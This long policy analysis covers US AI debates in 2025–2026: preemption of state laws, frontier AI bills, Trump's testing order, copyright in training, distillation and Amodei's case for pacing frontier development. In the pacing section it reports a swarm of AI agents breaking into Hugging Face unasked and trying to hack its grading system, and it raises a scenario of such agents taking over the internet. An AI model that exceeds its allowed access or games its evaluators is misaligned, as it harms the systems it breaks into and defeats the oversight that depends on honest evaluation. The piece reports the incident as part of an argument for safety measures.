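Five days after Trump signed the December order, Autumn Dorsey of the conservative Heritage Foundation used competition with China to argue against preemption. *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025) measures the race by how many people use AI. Dorsey wrote that China's government can order people and companies to adopt AI, while the American government has to persuade them. She cited surveys in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI products did more good than harm. In another survey, 81 percent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use. She argued that preempting state laws without replacing them would make Americans trust and use AI less.

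Dorsey is probably right that trust affects adoption, but these surveys are weak support for her conclusion. People who tell a pollster that laws would reassure them may not use AI more once the laws exist, and few could name their state's AI laws. Her argument is also mainly about using AI. It does little to rebut Thierer's, which is mainly about building AI, because a state law that reassures the public could still delay a new model.

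Dorsey and Thierer are closer on policy than their arguments suggest. Dorsey would accept preemption if Congress passed federal standards first, and Thierer also wanted a federal framework. They disagree about what should happen in the meantime. Thierer thinks Congress should promptly stop the patchwork of state laws, whereas Dorsey thinks families shouldn't be left without any protection while they wait for Congress.

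Much of the opposition to preemption has nothing to do with China. States were already responding to chatbots that encouraged self-harm or produced sexual content for minors, and Dorsey warned that preemption would leave families exposed to them. Many Republicans also believe in leaving such matters to the states, and 17 Republican governors had signed a letter against the moratorium. In a poll that Dorsey cited, 57 percent of Americans opposed putting preemption in the defense bill and 19 percent supported it. When asked what Congress should put first, 90 percent chose protecting children from chatbots over advancing the AI industry. The second question offered an easy choice, but the first result is a problem for any politician who wants to campaign on preemption.

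Anthropic agreed with the moratorium's supporters about China but opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times essay in June 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that he sympathized with the fear that inconsistent state laws would hurt America in its competition with China, and noted that he had argued for stronger chip controls. But he thought ten years was far too long to bar states from regulating AI when it was changing so fast. He wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test for dangers, after which Congress could reasonably override state laws on the subject. That September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Its position was consistent, because chip controls slow Chinese developers while a transparency law places a fairly small burden on a company like Anthropic.

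### The Great American AI Act and the bills that followed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Until then, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, had failed to find a Democrat willing to back a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him and wrote that Mythos had persuaded her.

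The draft Great American AI Act, released on June 4, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year and the power to license auditors and write binding rules. Developers would have had to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, much as they do under California's SB 53.

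The draft offered a single national rule, but not an especially light one. Bullock thought its federal duties would have been considerably stronger than the state laws they replaced, because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for what companies publish. His example was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's law by publishing only a cursory safety plan. A company that disliked following different state rules could reasonably have welcomed the draft, but anyone who thought that safety duties of any kind would let China pull ahead should have preferred the state laws.

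The draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No earlier statute uses that phrase, so nobody knows exactly which laws the draft would have preempted. Bullock expected courts to consider what a law does in practice as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A state law on selling chatbots might likewise be preempted if companies could obey it only by training their models differently.

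On that reading, the three-year freeze would have reached well beyond frontier safety. Bullock thought it would almost certainly have blocked a Texas law against developing AI to make child sexual abuse material, and possibly many of the states' laws on children's chatbots. He called the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption. He worried more that the freeze would block laws states might otherwise have passed between 2027 and 2029, when AI will probably be more dangerous than it was in 2026.

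Harsher critics included a House Democratic commission on AI, which rejected the draft within hours, writing that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

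By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone test advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mostly in how far they go:

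- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the original version, has not signed on to this one.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve.

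Trahan had accepted a three-year freeze on state laws in June, but her bill no longer included one by December. If Congress passed any of the three bills, companies would have to follow both the federal law and any stricter state laws, which is nearly the opposite of what Cruz and Thierer wanted. People who worry about China also have much more to object to in the SAFE AI Act than they did in SB 53, since a limit on the progress of American models would not apply to models from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

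None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The Democrats won the November midterms, and in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavier regulation. But any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

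### The testing order that Trump called off

Mythos had also changed minds in the administration. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might license AI models much as it approves drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him.

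The order officials finally drafted was much milder than Hassett's idea. Most of it was about protecting the government's own computers. It directed agencies to strengthen their defenses and hire more cybersecurity staff, and it created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate fixes for software flaws.

The disputed part set up voluntary testing of new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying and codebreaking, would lead classified tests of how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks, and use the results to decide which were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. These might include companies that needed to repair their software before hackers could use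 the model. The draft stated that nothing in this part authorized mandatory licensing.

According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House asked the heads of five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on Wednesday, May 20, to attend Trump's signing of the order the next afternoon. David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still had influence. He had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. On Wednesday night he began raising concerns, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff. Trump canceled the ceremony while some of the executives were already in the air.

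Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

Accounts differ on who else lobbied Trump. Politico reported only Sacks's call, but The Washington Post also reported calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Semafor's sources credited all three men too, and said they had found allies at the National Economic Council and among Vice President Vance's staff. Musk denied this, writing that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

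Sacks reportedly feared that companies would treat the voluntary review as a required license, and that a future administration could make it compulsory. Either change would delay new models, which would help China. His worry about future administrations has some basis, because the promise not to require licenses would not bind the next president. But a later president could seek mandatory testing whether or not Trump signed this order, so canceling it protected developers less than Sacks implied.

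*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported voluntary testing. Both companies compete directly with Chinese labs and would have had to submit their models, so they had good reason to object if the order threatened their lead. They may also have wanted clearer rules, because the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos without any published standard for deciding such cases.

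Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but took its drawbacks seriously. They called a 90-day window "a real cost in a fast-moving race" and thought officials could use their say over trusted partners to favor some companies. They also doubted that the government had enough staff, since developers had recently released six models within three months. They thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks. They argued that without the order, officials would still get access to new models, but through private deals and without stable rules.

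China may not have been Trump's only reason. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers" wanted the order. The second claim was wrong even about Trump's own supporters, since Steve Bannon and more than 60 other loyalists had sent him a letter that week urging him to make testing mandatory. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute has a stake in that result, but the Bannon letter suggests that the support was real.

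### The order he signed, and what came after

Trump signed the order privately on June 2, twelve days after canceling the ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that it was nearly identical to the draft Politico published in May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences. The government's window for access fell from 90 days to 30, still more than the 14 some companies wanted, and the Secretary of Commerce gained a formal role in the consultations.

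If Trump's main concern was that companies would release models three months late, the shorter window was a substantial concession to him. It doesn't address Sacks's other fear, that voluntary testing would turn into licensing. The signed order relies on the same sentence as the draft to rule out licensing, and the NSA still decides which models count. Sean Cooksey, a former lawyer for Vance who now works at BGR, concluded that Sacks had won on timing but lost overall.

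Trump also cited America's lead to justify the new order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by crediting that lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and adds that stronger security will enhance "our global AI dominance". Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had given the lead as his reason for rejecting the testing plan that the order adopted.

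The order satisfied neither side of the wider debate. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Thierer doubted that the testing would stay voluntary and called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

An action separate from the order soon made Thierer's doubts look reasonable. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class as Mythos. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Officials had used an export power to block an American company's product at home, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime and thought it showed why Congress should write proper rules. The episode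 also suggests that stopping the order in May would not have kept the government out of decisions about releases.

In August the leading companies agreed to the voluntary framework the order had called for. The administration decided not to publish it (Fortune, 2026), and smaller AI labs were unhappy. The case for preemption had relied heavily on the confusion state laws cause small companies, but those companies now faced a federal framework they couldn't read. Senate Democrats complained at the time that the administration was unclear about AI (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

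Trump and a group of chief executives then signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It asked companies for four layers of safety controls but set no penalties or timeline. Zuckerberg had drafted it after a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). If the reports about May are right, he had helped stop a voluntary federal testing plan four months earlier. His pledge, also voluntary, left more of the work to the companies, which may be why he preferred it.

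The accord now has deadlines. On December 3, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX met with Trump's AI task force and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal safety controls by January 31, 2027. Outside audits were among the requirements in SB 1047, which Andreessen Horowitz had said would let China take the lead.

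## Training on copyrighted work

Congress has never decided whether AI developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, so authors, newspapers and music companies have taken the question to court in dozens of lawsuits. OpenAI's warning to the White House that the race with China could turn on the answer rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Developers need enormous amounts of text, images and video to build better models, and much of that material is under copyright.
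2. Chinese developers can use it freely.
3. American courts or Congress might stop American developers from using it, or make them pay.
4. Chinese models would then overtake American ones.

The lead here is the gap between the best American and Chinese models. OpenAI did not estimate by how many months a ruling against fair use would shorten it.

### How much copyrighted work a model needs

AI developers would struggle to train models without copyrighted work. American copyright covers almost anything a person writes down, including forum posts and product reviews, so a developer who avoided all of it could not use most of the text on the internet.

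In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or openly licensed, and trained two small models on it. These did about as well as models of the same size from Meta's first two Llama generations, which had used unlicensed text and similar amounts of computing power. The permitted text was therefore not obviously worse, but there is much less of it. The larger training run used two trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3, a far better model of about the same size, on 36 trillion.

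A developer limited to text it can use for free would probably fall behind the leading AI developers. But developers could still buy licenses, so how much a ruling against fair use would hurt them depends on what licenses cost and whether enough rights holders would sell them.

### What Chinese law allows

OpenAI told the White House there was "little doubt" that Chinese developers would enjoy "unfettered access" to copyrighted data, as reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025). This misdescribes Chinese law. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer AI services to the public to train on data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and training AI is not among them. On paper,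 this is stricter than American fair use, which has no fixed list of permitted uses.

Chinese developers also face a censorship rule that has no American equivalent. Under a 2024 technical standard, they are supposed to reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", which covers a good deal of political writing.

Chinese courts have been more lenient than the statute suggests. Two early cases involved Chinese AI services that let users generate images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered one service to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, but refused to order it to delete training data because it had not trained the model itself. Courts in Hangzhou later ordered another platform to pay 30,000 yuan. They indicated that training could be lawful if the developer was not trying to reproduce a work's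 expression and did not unreasonably harm the work's owner.

Some Chinese rights holders have objected to training itself. In January 2025 the streaming company iQiyi sued MiniMax, a Shanghai AI developer, for allegedly training on its videos without permission. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California that September, so a Chinese company that sells its product to Americans can face copyright claims in American courts.

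OpenAI's account was closer to what happens in practice. DeepSeek wrote in a 2024 research paper that it had used about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a large online collection of pirated books. It is unlikely to have published this if it had expected serious trouble. Developers have little reason to ask for permission when they risk only a few thousand dollars in damages.

But American developers were also using pirated books. Anthropic and Meta both took books from "shadow libraries" like Anna's Archive, as JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* explains. So developers in the two countries had roughly the same access to pirated books, as OpenAI's filing had implied, but the Americans could later face very large bills for using them.

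### What American courts have decided

In fair use cases, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. Copying counts as "transformative" if it serves a new purpose or makes something new, which helps the defendant.

The US Copyright Office gave its opinion first, concluding in May 2025 that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). It was most doubtful that fair use would cover companies that copied huge numbers of works, especially pirated ones, to make products that compete with the originals. The day after the office released its report, the Trump administration tried to fire the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who is still challenging her removal.

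Two federal judges in California ruled the next month, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. He also approved of Anthropic buying and scanning print books, but held that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, described the settlement as the largest known copyright payout in American history.

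In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but reluctantly. He thought AI models could flood the market with competing books and discourage people from writing, a theory called market dilution. The authors suing Meta lost because they had barely argued this theory and offered no useful evidence for it. Chhabria said that in many other cases developers would have to pay. Book publishers took up the theory and made it central to new lawsuits against Meta and Google in 2026, according to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026).

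An AI company lost the first case to reach an appeals court. The start-up ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. ROSS trained it on questions that contractors had adapted from thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system did not generate new text.

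People who follow copyright disagree about how far that ruling reaches. Madigan (2026) wrote about it for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, under the headline *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

ROSS could have written its training questions from about ten million court opinions that nobody owns, but using the headnotes was quicker. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court said "ease is not a justification for copying", though necessity can be. OpenAI has a better claim to necessity than ROSS did, because no copyright-free collection of text is nearly as large as the internet. It is uncertain whether this would persuade a court, since the earlier cases that excused necessary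 copying were mostly about making pieces of software work together.

The biggest cases were still open in the autumn of 2026. On October 21, Judge Eumi Lee heard Anthropic and a group of music publishers argue over whether training Claude on song lyrics was fair use, but she did not rule (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026)). At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In the New York Times' case against OpenAI, the last written arguments on fair use were due on November 6 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026)).

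### Which officials relied on China

None of these fair use rulings was based on competition with China. Chhabria came closest to addressing the argument when he called "ridiculous" the claim that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology. He reasoned that the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars and would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as much as they said. ROSS told the Third Circuit that a ruling against it would hold back AI development, but lost.

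The Copyright Office considered American leadership in AI but reached the opposite conclusion to OpenAI's. It thought the country would lead most effectively by supporting both its technology companies and its creative industries.

President Trump sided with OpenAI in a speech on July 23, 2025, saying that paying for every article or book a model learned from was "not doable" and that "China's not doing it." The speech launched an AI Action Plan that did not address copyright. In March 2026, the White House took a more formal position in recommendations to Congress that followed Trump's order against state AI laws. It said that training on copyrighted material does not break the law but that the courts should settle the matter. It also suggested that Congress consider helping rights holders negotiate licenses as a group, but did not say when a developer would need a license.

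On September 1, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the OpenAI litigation, supporting fair use for AI training. It was apparently the government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases (Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*). Most of the legal argument does not concern foreign competition. The department's lawyers compared training to the young Joan Didion typing out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and said she owed him nothing for what she later wrote. They also rejected the market dilution theory and said Perlmutter's view deserved no deference.

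They used foreign competition to explain why the government cared. They wrote that rules that hold back American AI help "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered". In a footnote, they said paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law". They never named China, and they declined to say whether licensing would be an "existential threat" to the industry. Their position was much weaker than OpenAI's claim that the race would be over.

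The copyright scholar Sag (2026) mostly agreed with the filing but pointed out in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the judge is free to ignore it. ROSS also drew the Third Circuit's attention to the filing, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not help ROSS (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*). The Third Circuit ruled against ROSS less than three weeks later.

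Some members of Congress instead want more protection for copyright holders. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed letting people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted work without consent. In February 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act, which would require developers to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they had used. Disclosure alone would barely reduce the computing power or data available to developers, so it could do little to the US lead over China, except by making it easier for rights holders to sue.

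### Whether American developers could afford to pay

Rights holders say that licensing already works. In 2024 OpenAI signed a deal with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, that the Journal reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Even the $1.5 billion settlement did not cripple Anthropic, which had announced $13 billion in new investment the same week. (The settlement is a poor guide to the price of a license, because Anthropic was paying for past piracy and did not get permission for future training.)

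Sag objects that such deals cover a tiny fraction of the work needed to train a frontier model. Groups like ASCAP, which collects fees for songwriters, can manage millions of rights, but he thinks no market could handle the billions of works on the internet. He is probably right about one-to-one contracts, because a developer can negotiate with News Corp but not with everyone who has posted work online. If developers paid into a common fund, they would avoid most of that negotiation, though somebody would still have to decide who gets the money.

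The Justice Department objected for a different reason, that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford licenses. This is a reasonable worry about competition within America, but it weakens the argument about China, because the companies that build America's best models are mostly the ones with the most money. If they could pay and their smaller American rivals couldn't, the gap between the best American and Chinese models might barely change. America could still lose ground in adoption if fewer small companies released open models.

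The companies' strongest argument concerns damages for what they have already done. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work a company willfully infringes. For the books in the Anthropic settlement, the maximum would have been over $70 billion, nearly fifty times what Anthropic paid. A few judgments on that scale could bankrupt a leading developer, and MiniMax and DeepSeek face nothing comparable at home. But Congress could deal with this by capping damages or setting a standard fee, without making all training free.

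A ruling against fair use would raise American developers' costs, and in the worst case it could raise them enough to affect the country's lead over China. OpenAI's claim that such a ruling would end the race also assumes that neither Congress nor the market would provide a way for developers to pay for copyrighted work. That seems unlikely, given how much money developers and copyright holders both stand to lose.

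### The rights holders' own appeal to American strength

Rights holders make patriotic arguments too. The Hollywood figures who wrote to the White House in March 2025 said that arts and entertainment support more than 2.3 million American jobs and give the country influence abroad. They argued that America could lead in AI without giving up its lead in culture.

Licensing might still reduce the country's lead in AI, but that shows the country might lose something else by protecting the lead. Anyone weighing the policy ought to count that loss. Its size depends on whether AI models take readers and viewers away from human work. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* failed to produce evidence that they do, but rights holders may produce better evidence in the newer cases.

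They also accuse the AI companies of wanting to copy China. For years, the US Trade Representative has kept China on its priority watch list of countries that protect intellectual property poorly. American officials can't easily complain to Beijing about piracy while citing Beijing's tolerance of it as a reason to relax the rules at home. A defender of OpenAI could answer that piracy differs from fair use, and that selling copies of a film is much worse than learning from it. Alsup drew the same distinction when he approved of training but not of the pirated library, so this answer does not help companies that got their training data from pirates.

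### Distillation and the companies' own work

OpenAI and Anthropic object to Chinese companies training on their models' outputs, known as distillation, much as publishers object to AI companies training on their work. US security agencies sided with the AI companies in the September 2026 advisory, a week after the Justice Department had defended OpenAI's training on copyrighted work.

The companies can defend both positions. Distillers break terms of service they agreed to, often using fake accounts, whereas many of the web pages that American developers copied were open to anyone. Distillers are also trying to build a direct substitute for the model they copy. A model trained on a novel is a different kind of product, although it may help someone write a competing novel.

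The ruling against ROSS supports AI companies here, though it is also the ruling they would most like courts to read narrowly. ROSS copied a competitor's work to train a substitute for it. According to Brinsa, its staff also tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login, by posing as a lawyer in solo practice, and through a student account. That is much like what Anthropic says Chinese labs did to Claude. Copyright may not help Anthropic, however, because American law generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author.

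The defense is weaker where the companies themselves acted like the distillers. Anthropic and Meta got pirated books, and many publishers' terms of service forbid scraping. OpenAI argues that training is fair because a model learns patterns from existing work and makes something new, but the same description would fit a DeepSeek model trained on ChatGPT's answers.

The argument about China is the hardest part to apply consistently. If American developers should be free to train on novels because Chinese developers do it anyway, they should also be free to train on Claude's answers, which Chinese developers apparently use on a large scale. That would save smaller American companies a lot of money and might help them keep up with Moonshot and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid training on their models' answers because they want to be paid for work that was expensive to produce.

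## Using the lead to buy time for safety

Opponents of state AI laws, federal testing and copyright licensing usually warn that anything that slows American developers helps China. Some safety advocates accept the warning but conclude that the United States should lengthen its lead so that its developers can use some of it to slow down, test their systems and fix them before China catches up. Dario Amodei gradually came to this position over three essays in 2026. The lead he means is the gap in months between the best American and Chinese models.

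### How a lead buys time

Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead and decide to work at half speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The Chinese developers catch up after 24 months, in which the Americans have made 12 months' worth of progress and so gained 12 extra months to work on safety. However the Americans spread the slowdown, they can't gain more time than their original 12-month lead unless something slows the Chinese developers too.

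Chip controls and securing model weights are both supposed to preserve the lead, so that it can buy time for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner had warned that theft of the weights could wipe out the lead almost at once.

The example assumes that Chinese developers make progress on their own. If they depend heavily on distilling American models, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than 24 months. American officials who blame distillation for China's progress therefore have less reason to fear a slowdown than they might think.

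### Amodei's three essays

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Companies would have to submit their largest models to qualified outside testers, who would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would also have to protect their weights and report serious incidents promptly. Anthropic had previously asked mainly for disclosure laws, because rules written before the dangers were clear might have targeted the wrong ones, but Amodei thought Claude Mythos had made the dangers clear.

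In a separate part of the essay, on China, he returned to his 2024 idea of a coalition of democracies that denies its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. He credited export controls with much of America's lead and called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step toward tightening them. His reasons were mainly military and political. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. In June he wanted both safety rules and a longer lead, but he justified them separately and did not ask developers to slow down.

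By September 12, Amodei thought they should. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about that summer because developers were using it to build its next generation. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

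He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He wrote that studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

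His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

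Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but Amodei set a limit on the second. In a critical reply, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes him as writing that the slowdown is "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and even if nothing went wrong, they could let China dominate democracies militarily.

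Amodei therefore asked Washington to protect the lead while companies used it to work on safety. He wanted the government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also asked for a crackdown on smuggling, on unauthorized distillation and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. Washington restricted that overseas use two months later. He had been asking for chip controls since at least 2024, but now he had a new reason for them. He argued that each month they add to the lead is a month American developers can spend on safety.

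Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with the essay within hours. According to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*, President Trump said that pacing would give China an advantage and called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Amodei's limit is meant to answer that objection, since America stays ahead if the slowdown is shorter than its lead. But the limit works only if someone can measure the lead fairly accurately while companies are using it up. Estimates can differ by months, as David Sacks's and Amodei's did in January 2025. A company that trusted the higher estimate could slow down for too long if the lower one was right. Chinese labs may also have better models than the ones they have released. A cautious developer would therefore have to keep its slowdown well below the limit, and would get less time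 for safety than the lead seems to offer.

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers with five parts:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine each model, and the government can block a release or even a training run.
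- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency can lengthen the wait.
- Once models reach certain levels of capability, companies can't train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

In September he had also considered capping the computing power companies use for research. He now preferred capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

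He also wanted states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas. He had been more open to federal preemption in June 2025, and he is evidently less worried now about the patchwork of state rules that others say will help China.

Part 2 still asked Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backed three bills on export controls, the two he had named in June and the Chip Security Act. Amodei told people who feared his rules would help China that America had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

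He continued to oppose a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A week later he said he would support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two statements are more compatible than they seem, because a freeze that binds everyone would not reduce anyone's lead.

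### What Anthropic did itself

Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January, to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff could use it immediately. Amodei described these steps as experiments and said no incident had caused the delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

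The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", noting that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. But modeling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

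Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks, but that can set it back by only three days because its researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime. The model they start training in January will presumably be better than the one they would have started in November.

Lifland was more impressed by the waiting periods. He estimated that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait while AI was taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a 60- to 90-day wait, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

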